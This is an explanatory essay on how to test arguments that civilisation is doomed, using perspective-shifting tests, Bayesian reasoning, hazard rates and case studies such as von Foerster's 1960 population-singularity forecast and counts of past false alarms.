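# Evaluating arguments that civilisation is doomed: what the viewpoints of other eras can and cannot test

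## What a doom argument claims and how another era could test it

A doom argument is an argument that civilisation will probably end, collapse or permanently lose most of its value, usually within a stated time. Religious prophets, economists, physicists and computer scientists have all made such arguments. They are hard to check. The astronomer Carl Sagan remarked that apocalyptic pronouncements "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) quotes this remark in its survey of how researchers quantify such risks.

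Waiting is no use as a test of a prediction that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to see it come true, so people have looked for other tests. One kind, the perspective-shifting argument, tests a claim by asking how it would look to someone in another era. We can move the argument to another time, by asking whether the same reasoning would have convinced a Roman that the world was about to end. We can also move the person judging it, by asking whether a farmer of 1700, shown the present, would call it a catastrophe. Whether the answer is useful depends a good deal on what the doom argument claims and how it reaches its conclusion.

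### Four outcomes and two time claims

The plainest meaning of doom is human extinction, for example through an asteroid impact or a pandemic that leaves no survivors. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because of the eventual "heat death" of the universe, so the catastrophe is premature extinction. She also doesn't count it as a disaster in itself if Homo sapiens evolves into another species, provided the successors are intelligent and sentient too. Extinction also differs from the apocalypse of scripture. According to an essay in The Conversation (2019) on the history of the idea, a judgement day reveals the moral point of history, while extinction leaves nobody for whom history could have a point.

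A collapse followed by recovery is different from a permanent one. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He saw the bigger difference between the two wars, because the 99 per cent war leaves humanity a future that could last as long as the Earth stays habitable, at least another billion years. Nick Bostrom quotes the passage in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), and writes elsewhere in the paper that one might expect people to rebuild civilisation eventually even after a complete collapse. Anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would not occur.

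Writers on the subject use the term existential catastrophe for human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. The term does not cover a collapse followed by recovery, however many people die. Greaves gives three examples of permanent loss without immediate extinction. In the first, a war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. In the second, a totalitarian regime takes lasting control of the whole world and most later people live badly under it. In the third, extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, but extinction comes no sooner.

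The replacement of our values is the hardest outcome to classify. Hanson (2023), in *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, assumes that human cultures are very plastic, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon hold values quite unlike ours, with or without artificial intelligence, and this could happen without deaths or collapse. Whether it counts as doom depends on who is judging and by what standard. Bostrom also treats existential risk as a partly evaluative concept.

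A prediction of any of these outcomes may or may not have a deadline. "Civilisation will collapse before 2100" predicts doom by a date, and people can check it in 2100. "Humanity will die out one day" predicts doom eventually, and on present physics it is true. Bostrom says that if the heat death ends humanity after it has realised a reasonably large part of its potential, that counts as an existential success. Much confusion comes from switching between doom by a date and doom eventually. *Levels of Doom*, an online essay about AI, says that the word "doom" is ambiguous both about the outcome (extinction, or humans merely losing power) and about when to assess it.

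### Four forms of argument

Some doom arguments extrapolate a trend, as Heinz von Foerster did in 1960 with an equation for world population that goes to infinity in 2026. *Memetic Judo #1*, an essay responding to people who dismiss warnings about AI, offers a looser case, which its author credits to the AI-safety advocate Connor Leahy. The argument is that swords do more damage than clubs, an exploding TNT factory can destroy a city block, and nuclear weapons could flatten city after city, so the "blast radius" of technology will eventually cover the whole Earth. The growth is real, but the argument gives no date, and it lacks a reason to think that the growth will continue until a technology can destroy the whole planet and that somebody will then set it off.

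Other arguments describe a mechanism, a chain of events ending in disaster. Martin Hellman, whose work Beard and colleagues report, estimated the chance that a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis leads to nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four events in sequence. If each event had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen. A strength of such an argument is that critics can dispute each event separately. But the estimate depends on listing the right events, and it leaves out any other route to the same war.

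A third approach is to generalise from past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can infer from them how often large ones occur. People also use this approach to argue against doom, saying that because every past prediction of the end has failed, this one will too.

The remaining form of argument is based on one's own place in history and uses hardly any evidence about hazards. In the best-known example, the doomsday argument, a person infers from their position in the order of all human births that future births will probably not vastly outnumber past ones.

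Some of these forms of argument can be applied to other eras more easily than others. Romans had a place in the order of births, and their population was growing or shrinking at some rate, so a Roman could in principle have argued from either fact. But a mechanism that begins with the launch of a nuclear missile could not have operated in AD 100, because there were no nuclear missiles.

### Four ways to change the era

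The earlier-date test applies a doom argument's reasoning to the evidence available at an earlier date, to check whether it would have misled people then. The earlier reasoner, someone in the past who runs the argument for himself, should be given only what people knew at the time. This is less simple than it sounds, because people then also believed things that nobody believes now. The astronomer Edmond Halley thought that comets had wiped out whole worlds of species, but that civilisation had re-emerged after each cataclysm. At a dinner party in the 1760s, somebody asked Denis Diderot whether humans would go extinct. He said yes, but added that the same two-legged animal would evolve again after several million years. According to The Conversation, this was close to the only view anyone held at the time. A modern argument that extinction forfeits everything would have failed on those premises.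 The result of the test for the 1760s therefore depends partly on whether the earlier reasoner is allowed to believe, as Diderot did, that humans would evolve again.

Suppose someone shows an ancestor the later world and asks whether it is good. The ancestor has to judge that world but not forecast it. Hanson suspects that if most people in the past had really understood what changes were coming, they would have voted against most of them. If that is so, and if they would have been wrong, then horror at a strange future is weaker evidence that the future is bad. This test applies only to claims about value, not to factual claims such as that an asteroid is coming.

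The randomly placed observer could be living at any point in history and does not know which. We can use this viewpoint to ask how often a rule of inference would give the right answer if people at every date followed it. If humanity lasts for 10,000 generations and each concludes that it is the last, only one is right. This is a good reason to distrust the rule when it is used without other evidence, but it gives us little reason to distrust astronomers who have found a large comet on a collision course, because nearly all the other generations had found no such thing.

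The later observer looks back from after the predicted date. She knows more than anyone did beforehand, but hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known, will affect how she judges those who gave or ignored the warning. If humanity has gone extinct, there is no later observer. Even someone who survives a catastrophe may not know whether it was existential. Greaves imagines an evaluator speaking shortly after a totalitarian government has taken over the world with the help of AI. The evaluator cannot be certain that a large part of the future's value has gone as long as some chance remains that the regime will fall, even though the takeover seems very likely to be permanent and it would be natural to call it an existential catastrophe.

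### How far a failed test should move a belief

A doom argument fails the earlier-date test if, for example, it would have convinced people with the evidence available in 1800 that civilisation would end by 1900. How much this failure should count against the argument today depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

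Some invented figures show how it works. Call an argument sound if its evidence really supports its conclusion as strongly as its author maintains. Sound arguments can still fail, since an argument that rightly gives its conclusion an 80 per cent chance will mislead people one time in five. So let sound arguments fail the test 20 per cent of the time and unsound ones 60 per cent. Now take 100 arguments, half of them sound. Ten of the 50 sound arguments fail, and 30 of the 50 unsound ones. Of the 40 failures, then, ten are sound, and someone who gave the argument a credence (a degree of belief) of 50 per cent should drop to 25 per cent. The same sum in odds is quicker:

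odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1:1 × (0.20 / 0.60) = 1:3

If an argument fails the test, a person who was 90 per cent confident that it was sound (odds of 9:1) would end at 75 per cent (3:1). A pass raises confidence. Because 40 sound arguments and 20 unsound ones pass, a person who began at 50 per cent would end at about 67 per cent.

All of this assumes that the hazard existed at the earlier date. If someone had argued in 1800 that engineered viruses would end civilisation, the century would still have passed without such a plague, whether or not the argument is a good one today, because nobody could engineer a virus then. Sound and unsound arguments of this kind fail equally often, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence stays at 50 per cent. Such cases are not rare. Bostrom thinks that most of the largest risks come from technologies that people have yet to develop,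 and humanity has no record of surviving such threats.

Lowering one's credence in the argument does not lower the probability of doom by the same amount. Someone might think doom 80 per cent likely if the argument is sound and 10 per cent likely if it is not, because other arguments for doom exist. If their credence in the argument then falls from 50 to 25 per cent, their probability of doom falls from 45 to 27.5 per cent. The prior, meaning the probability one assigns before looking at the evidence, also matters. Beard and colleagues observe that the prior is relatively unimportant in most of science because new evidence keeps correcting it. But evidence about existential catastrophe is sparse, so a poor prior can persist for a long time.

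### Reference classes and hazard rates

People usually draw a starting probability from a reference class, the set of cases or observers to which they assign the present case. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of car insurance. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the past accidents of drivers in the same city, and can narrow the class by age or type of car. But any case belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the choice of class. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They have often treated it as a difficulty only for those who define probability by observed frequencies, but Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that rival accounts have versions of it too, including the account that defines probability as a degree of belief.

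The choice of reference class is very open for doom. A reader commenting on the essay *AI might kill everyone* began with mammals. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests about a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction per decade. Humans are mammals, but they are also the only species with nuclear weapons, and that class has a single member whose history is not over. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for extinction caused by AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects all of these, arguing that none bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

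The mammal figure is an example of a hazard rate, the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given period, provided it has not happened before. If the rate is r in every period, the chance of surviving one period is 1 − r, and the chance of surviving n periods is (1 − r)^n. At 1 per cent a century, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries (0.99^10) and about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred. For any constant rate above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero as the number of periods grows. The same hazard rate can therefore support both the mild claim that there is a 1 per cent chance of doom this century and the drastic claim that doom is certain at some unspecified date.

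But the rate need not stay constant. If it began at 1 per cent and halved every century, the chance of surviving would never fall below 98 per cent. Bostrom gives some reasons to expect a fall in the very long run. Self-sustaining colonies in space would put part of humanity beyond the reach of any disaster confined to one planet, and a civilisation that had safely developed nearly every possible technology would have few dangerous ones left to discover. But he expects larger risks later this century as new technologies arrive. If he is right, a hazard rate estimated from the Roman centuries would be too low for our own time and perhaps too high for the distant future.

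## Running the same argument from an earlier date

Written out in full, the earlier-date test has four premises:

1. The reasoning needs only evidence of a kind that people could have had at some earlier time t.
2. Run on the evidence of time t, it predicts doom by a date that has now passed.
3. Doom did not come by that date.
4. Nothing that matters to the reasoning has changed since t.

If all four premises are true, the reasoning would have misled people at time t, and we have no grounds for trusting it more now. Anyone who wants to keep the doom argument has to deny at least one of them.

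The first premise fails when the evidence is new, as it is for astronomers who have just found a comet on a collision course with Earth. The second fails if the argument predicts that doom will come eventually but gives no date. People rarely dispute the third.

Most disputes are about the fourth premise. People who extrapolate a trend can escape the test by denying this premise and saying that conditions have changed since t. But their extrapolation assumes that conditions will stay as they are until doomsday, so they then need a reason to think that conditions will not change again before then.

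The test is a special case of an older philosophical objection, that an argument "proves too much" if the same steps would also establish something known to be false. In the eleventh century Anselm of Canterbury argued that God must exist because a being than which nothing greater can be conceived would be less great if it existed only in the mind. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same steps would prove the existence of a perfect island. His reply is a reason to think Anselm's argument is flawed, but it doesn't identify the flaw. In the earlier-date test, the known falsehood is that civilisation has already ended. One false conclusion refutes a strict proof, but it only lowers confidence in an argument that doom is probable.

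### A growth rate that rises with population

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, published an article in Science with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They calculated by extrapolation that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that appeared in the article's title and has now passed. They rejected the Malthusian fear of famine, and wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

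Ecologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply, but they compete for food and their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought humans might be different because they can communicate and form coalitions. A larger population might be better at producing food and fending off hazards, and so grow faster. In their model, the growth rate per person rises with the number of people.

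The simplest version makes the growth rate proportional to the population N, so that it equals cN for some constant c. The number of people added per year is the growth rate times the population:

dN/dt = cN × N = cN²

Dividing both sides by N² and integrating gives

1/N = c(t₀ − t), and so N = 1 / [c(t₀ − t)]

Here t₀ is a fixed date that depends on the starting population and c. As t approaches t₀, the denominator shrinks to zero and N grows without limit. This is hyperbolic growth, and t₀ is a singularity, a point where a quantity goes to infinity.

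The formula makes the population infinite in a finite time because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Suppose that 200 years remain before t₀. The population doubles in the first 100 years, again in the next 50, again in the next 25, and so on. These intervals add up to 200 years, so infinitely many doublings fit before t₀. In exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, and the population is finite at every date.

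The authors did not assume that the growth rate was exactly proportional to the population. They let it vary as N^(1/k), which leads by the same steps to N = K / (t₀ − t)^k, and they found the three constants by fitting the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the simple version above is nearly right. The estimates deviated from the curve by about 7 per cent, and the margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way. That margin is too wide to pick out a day, although the decimal .87 falls in mid-November. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that von Foerster chose the day as a joke because it was his birthday.

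Von Foerster and his co-authors also thought their extrapolation was short, since it went only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. It is short in years but long in doublings of the population. On their formula, the population had doubled just under five times between the time of Christ and 1958. It would have had to double another six times by January 2026, with infinitely many doublings still to come before mid-November. The curve could not have held to the last day in any case, because a pregnancy takes nine months and the formula has the population doubling in a single week when two weeks remain.

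### Thirty good years

The forecast did well at first. Pielke's *Doomsday Friday* (2026) compares the formula's values with the actual population in several years. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the world's population reached four billion in 1974, five billion in 1987 and eight billion in 2022. NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026) gives a figure for 2025 that matches the formula's value for the middle of that year.

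| Year | Formula (billions) | World population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |
| mid-2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

The supposedly absurd formula therefore underestimated world population until the late 1980s. Umpleby lists a 1987 article of his in *Papers on World Population* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and population was indeed ahead of the formula's schedule. In a 2026 essay for Science, quoted by Nautilus, the economist Javier Birchenall writes that hyperbolic growth "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. According to the historian Alan MacEachern, in an article that SciTechDaily (2026) adapted from The Conversation, the formula performed well until about 1993.

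The formula's good record on total population hid an earlier failure. From 1960 to 1974 the world's population grew by about 2.1 per cent a year, faster than the 1.7 per cent the formula implied. From 1974 to 1987 it grew by about 1.7 per cent a year, slower than the implied 2.1 per cent. Because the population had grown faster than predicted in the first period, it stayed above the formula's curve for years after growth had begun to slow. Cohen told Popular Science that population growth reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s. So the assumption that growth would keep accelerating failed about 30 years before the forecast of total population did. Someone checking the argument long before its predicted date would have learned more from the growth rate than from the size of the population.

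The economic demographer Dean Spears says that von Foerster misunderstood why the population had been growing. Better food, sanitation and medicine had kept more children alive, while families had not become much larger. Growth slowed because death rates can fall only so far, and parents tend to have fewer children once most children survive. On this account, the boom could happen only once, however well people cooperated.

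Cohen and Spears differ on what anyone could have known in 1960. Cohen says nobody knew the peak was happening. Spears says specialists understood the source of the growth and never had any reason to expect it to stay so fast. The two views are compatible if specialists had good reason to expect a slowdown but couldn't date it. That would also explain why, for two or three decades, many of them predicted population totals less accurately than von Foerster even though they were right about the kind of change that was coming.

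### The observer in 200 BCE

The 1960 article includes something close to an earlier-date test of its own argument. It calculates that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence available to him, Elizabeth I of England to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. If these figures are right, people making the argument at earlier dates would have arrived at roughly the same date, with a smaller error as the evidence grew, rather than a series of false doomsdays. In 1960, the argument would therefore have seemed to pass the test.

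But Charlemagne, Elizabeth and Napoleon all lived within the 2,000 years used to fit the curve. A curve that fits a period well will usually look good from most dates in that period, so a harder test would start from a date outside it.

According to Birchenall, an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated population trends from the Neolithic, when farming began, would have expected the population to reach its present-day size by the year 1000. The 1960 formula gives about 190 million people for that year, less than a fortieth of today's population. Extrapolations from successive periods therefore give very different answers for the same year.

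The example doesn't fit the four premises perfectly. Nobody in 200 BCE had estimates of world population, so we have to give the observer evidence he could have had only in principle. Eight billion people are also not an apocalypse, so the example shows a failure of the method rather than a failed prediction of doom. But von Foerster and his co-authors used the same method, and the year 1000 is long past, so we can check the result.

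The observer exposes the assumption that the conditions of growth persist. Birchenall thinks that the mathematics and modelling of 1960 were sound, and that the mistake was to treat the demographic features of one period as lasting. Von Foerster and his colleagues could have noticed the problem in their own article. When they ran their formula backwards to find the date at which only one human was alive, they got about 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe. They attributed this to their assumption about communication, which loses its meaning in the very distant past. They accepted that their formula stopped applying at some point in the past, but did not look for a similar limit in the next 66 years.

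A careful reader in 1960 could not have dismissed the forecast using the observer in 200 BCE alone. Suppose the reader counted two breaks in the trend between 200 BCE and 1960, one when Neolithic growth ended and one when industry accelerated growth. That is about one break every 1,080 years. If breaks occur at that constant rate, the chance of one in the 66 years from 1960 to 2026 is about 6 per cent, which leaves a 94 per cent chance that the trend lasts until doomsday. Two breaks give only a very rough rate, and the reader could have justified a higher chance of a break, but only with evidence from demography or from the impossibility of an infinite population.

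The observer's case also doesn't show which direction the next change will take. World population passed 1 billion around 1800 and 2 billion in 1927. Someone who expected the next doubling to take another 127 years would have predicted 4 billion for 2054, but it came in 1974. This forecast would have made the opposite mistake by predicting too little growth. Anyone who concludes from the failed extrapolation in 200 BCE that trends always flatten out is also extrapolating, and their conclusion has the same weakness.

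Birchenall makes the point with a mock forecast, which extends Japan's current population loss of 0.77 per cent a year to the whole world and concludes that the planet will be empty by Tuesday 5 May 3108. A steady loss at that rate would still leave almost 2 million people, so the date must rest on some further assumption. Within one lifetime, extrapolating current trends has produced forecasts of doom from both overcrowding and depopulation.

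The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) reads the break differently in *1960*. He takes von Foerster's curve to describe a loop in which more people produce more technology, and better technology supports more people. In the 1960s population growth slowed and the loop stopped working, so the singularity was, in his word, "cancelled". Machinery made up for some of the missing people, but societies were no longer turning population growth into more researchers at the old pace. He adds that artificial intelligence might restart the loop by letting people turn money directly into researchers.

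If Alexander is right, the trend failed because one link in it broke, and acceleration could return if something replaced that link. The population data show the slowdown, but the claim that a loop between people and ideas drove the earlier growth is a theory about its cause, and Spears's account of falling death rates gives that loop a much smaller part. Alexander marked the post "very speculative" (SSC Podcast, 2019), but it is still a useful warning about the fourth premise. A condition that has changed once can change back, so the failure of a forecast in 2026 doesn't settle whether similar reasoning will fail in 2060.

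### A condition, a joke and a proposal

Defenders of the 1960 article can say that its authors never made the prediction that failed. Their subtitle says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over the past two millennia. It did not grow that way, so nothing has refuted the statement. Pielke takes the forecast in this sense, and says that the authors demonstrated that the trend could not continue for another century. The reasoning is then quite different from a doom argument:

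- If growth continues as before, the population will become infinite by about 2026.
- The population cannot become infinite.
- Therefore growth will not continue as before until 2026.

This argument is valid and its conclusion turned out to be true. But it doesn't show whether growth would stop through famine, war or smaller families. It is a warning only with the added premise that growth would stop in some terrible way unless people acted, and the curve contains no evidence for that premise.

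Von Foerster and his co-authors did not always keep to the condition either. They concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations, and wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years. When mathematicians and demographers wrote to Science to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", von Foerster and his co-authors defended both their mathematics and their conclusions, according to SciTechDaily. So the conditional reading exempts only part of the article from the earlier-date test, which can fairly be applied to the confident passages.

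The defence that the article was a joke is weaker. MacEachern told Gibbs that he doesn't think von Foerster and his colleagues believed humanity would end on that day. Von Foerster had once been a stage magician, and many commentators took the article as a tongue-in-cheek remark on population fears. But other people used the equation in earnest. Textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited it, usually at face value. A witness from the chemical industry told a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 that the coming population explosion made pesticides necessary, and the equation also came up in a US Supreme Court abortion case in 1971. Whether a forecasting method works also doesn't depend on whether it was meant seriously. Naming a day can be excused as a joke, but the curve was wrong by tens of billions of people years before that day.

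The last defence is that the article proposed a remedy, a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population constant. The article said that this meant cutting the birth rate to about half, or a little over two children per family. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half the 1960 rate. MacEachern writes that the forecasts began to fail because the world started to do what the article had recommended.

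A forecast that fails because people heeded it isn't evidence of bad reasoning, but the timing and causes of the fall make that explanation unlikely here. Growth peaked within a few years of the article. Pielke attributes the later fall in births to the choices families made as incomes rose, schooling expanded and people moved to cities. Some governments did act on the fear of overpopulation, with forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, but Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without coercion. The world ended up roughly where the authors wanted it, but mostly for other reasons, so their forecast deserves little credit for preventing what it predicted.

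Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, is harsher. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) summarises his November 2026 article for The Conversation, which draws five lessons from the episode. He thinks science should inform a debate while advocates try to win it, and he regards doomsday as the advocate's ultimate worst case, more a rhetorical device than a serious scientific argument. He warns that people lose trust in scientists they suspect of exaggerating. He also argues that how someone builds a model determines in advance which results it can produce, and that von Foerster designed the equation to reach the result he wanted.

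The derivation partly supports him. If the growth rate rises as a positive power of the population, an infinite population at some finite date follows from the algebra, and no data could have made the curve level off. But the data helped determine the date. If the 24 estimates had shown a growth rate that hardly rose with population, the fitted power would have been tiny, and doomsday would have fallen in the remote future instead of 2026.

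Woolhouse wants scientists who issue warnings today, such as those in a prominent October 2026 report that names 17 major catastrophic threats, to say how their forecasts differ from von Foerster's. This is reasonable, and the earlier-date test suggests that they should name the conditions that have to persist for the predicted disaster to happen, and explain why those conditions should last until then. Von Foerster and his co-authors named theirs, the capacity of a growing population to cooperate ever more effectively. Their evidence that this would keep accelerating growth was that their curve had fitted the past.

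## Whether past false alarms count against new warnings

Von Foerster's failed forecast counts against people who reason as he did. But people also use failed predictions about overpopulation against warnings that have nothing to do with population. Their argument runs like this:

1. People have often predicted disaster.
2. Nearly all of those predictions were wrong.
3. The new warning is of the same kind.
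4. So the new warning is probably wrong.

This is an induction, an inference from observed cases to an unobserved one. Unlike the earlier-date test, it relies only on how other people's warnings turned out, not on how the new warning's author reasons. People have often predicted disaster, but whether nearly all of those predictions were wrong depends on which warnings we count and how we score them. Calling the new warning "the same kind" is also a choice of reference class.

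### Coffee and chain reactions

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. The argument is that rulers once thought coffee houses were dangerous, coffee turned out to be fine, and so AI will be fine too. Scott Alexander criticised this argument in a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten. He says the coffee case proves only that people once worried about something that didn't happen, which everybody already knew.

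How much a past false alarm tells us depends on how the arguer found it. Suppose we don't know whether 10 per cent or 90 per cent of past warnings came true. Someone who looks for a false alarm will find one in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the example tells us nothing about which figure is right. If we drew one warning at random and it was false, that result would be nine times as probable if 10 per cent came true as if 90 per cent did (0.9 against 0.1). Alexander draws the same distinction, though he thinks even a random draw would tell us little about AI, because we have so much other evidence about what is dangerous.

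He also lists cases of the opposite mistake: people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol, OxyContin and al-Qaeda until each had hurt a lot of people. We could learn something from either list only if we showed that one kind of mistake is more common than the other, and he doubts that anyone has done so.

The opposite list doesn't quite answer the induction, which is about the share of warnings that come true. Harm from a danger nobody warned about shows that a lack of warnings is no sign of safety, but it doesn't change that share. Leaded petrol is a better example than it first looks, because it counts as a warning that came true. It has a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, which mostly covers cases where early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action.

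Alexander then admits that his own side uses an argument of the same form as the coffee argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions as impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Russell uses the story to warn against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. Alexander had thought this a good argument for humility, but people have also called perpetual motion machines impossible, and they were right. A single counterexample refutes only a claim of absolute certainty, which few people make.

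The coffee story is also weak because the fear was partly justified. Monarchs worried that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and Alexander notes that people who met in them helped to organise the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. The pseudonymous blogger algon33 extends this point in a 2025 essay, *The Doomers Were Right*. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did weaken the habit of memorising long poems. The essay gives little evidence for some of its other examples, such as the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. algon33 grants that the old warnings were wrong about the scale of the harm, and thinks the benefits were worth it.

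The warning that coffee houses would produce rebels was right, but the warning that they would destroy society was wrong. Only the second is a doom argument. Two people who agree about what happened can therefore see a history full of good warnings or a history of false alarms, depending on whether they score the milder claim or the stronger one.

### Counting the alarms

A few researchers have tried to count false alarms. The European Environment Agency's editors had invited industry representatives to submit cases of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, and received no suitable ones. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in a later volume in 2013, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation, and checked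 each against reviews by international scientific bodies, then national ones, then journal articles. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 per cent) that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
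| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize called southern corn leaf blight. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

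Their question was about regulation, though, and ours is about warnings. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false, but it isn't among the four false alarms because health agencies never acted on it. Counting only the 28 real risks and those four, about 88 per cent of the warnings were right. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false as well, the figure falls to 65 per cent (28 of 43), and if the 32 unsettled cases were too, it falls to 37 per cent (28 of 75). Even the lowest figure is far from "nearly all wrong". The cases also came largely from critics of regulation, who were looking for false alarms, so a random sample of warnings would probably contain a higher proportion of real risks.

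However, the scoring favours the warnings. Acid rain counts as a real risk because a US government programme found in 1996 that it had damaged some highly sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir at high elevations. The programme also reported that most forests were not known to have suffered. Many of the 88 cases come from the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which treats a scare as unfounded even where people exaggerated a real but very small risk. The two sides apply different thresholds, as with the coffee houses.

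How often warnings prove true also varies by source. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* explains that he chose these because enough time had passed to judge many of them. Warnings that reached the press from scientists working conventionally at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. The record of past warnings from the same kind of source is therefore a better guide to a new warning than the record of all past warnings.

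None of these cases is about the end of civilisation. The nearest thing to a count of doom forecasts is *Apocalypse now?* (2021), in which David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University studied 79 predictions of climate catastrophe dating back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed, and all 48 were wrong. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from their university, adds that the average time to the predicted catastrophe barely changed, from 22 years in the 11 predictions made before 2000 to 21 years in the 68 later ones.

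Taken at face value, this is strong evidence. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for someone who starts with no idea how often a thing happens. If it has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2) = (0 + 1) / (48 + 2) = 2 per cent

But the formula assumes independent trials, and these predictions were not independent. The biologist Paul Ehrlich and Prince Charles made them repeatedly, and Charles set new dates when the old ones passed. If the 48 predictions amount to only eight independent ones, the chance rises to 10 per cent.

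The sample is also skewed. The entry for Rode and Fischbeck's *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* (2019) describes it as a collection of statements by public figures, compiled from online sources and internet searches. Searches find prominent statements most easily, and the two researchers found that forecasts that didn't mention uncertainty were more prominent. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 per cent of their forecasts, and other people did so in fewer than half of theirs. So the list probably contains too many confident predictions by people without scientific training, and its record is a poor guide to how reliable a climatologist's cautious forecast is. Fischbeck says that much of the underlying science is solid, and that the weak step is usually predicting how a climate event, such as a rise in sea level, will affect people.

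Rode remarks that people can observe the outcome of a truly apocalyptic forecast only when it fails. This is strictly true of extinction, but ecosystem collapse or flooded cities would leave plenty of witnesses, so we can learn something when those forecasts fail.

Specific evidence can substantially raise even a low starting probability. Suppose someone gives a warning a 2 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1:49, and then finds evidence that is 50 times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false. The odds become 50:49, or about even. The record of failed warnings is a reason to demand good evidence for a new one, but we still have to examine that evidence.

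### Why the same fear returns

To explain the long run of false alarms, Ben Landau-Taylor argues in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) that the public had no great fear of technology destroying civilisation until the First World War. Some nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but hardly anyone else shared the worry. After 1918, the fear that new weapons would end civilisation was widespread. Fears of radioactive fallout, overpopulation, pollution, global warming and AI followed.

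He thinks most of these fears developed in the same way. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and given their assumptions, they are usually right. Some of them then argue more loosely in public that it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story and drop the caveats. People wait 20 or 30 years for the apocalypse, and when it doesn't come, most lose interest, though no one has refuted the original argument. The 20-year horizon that Rode and Fischbeck found fits this account well.

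If Landau-Taylor is right that the public always has an appetite for doom stories, then a story's popularity is poor evidence that it is true, since it would have spread whether or not it was true. But the same people would also spread and exaggerate a true warning. He accepts this, and says we should judge each prediction on its technical merits. His history also covers only perhaps half a dozen popular fears in a little over a century, and he chose which ones to discuss.

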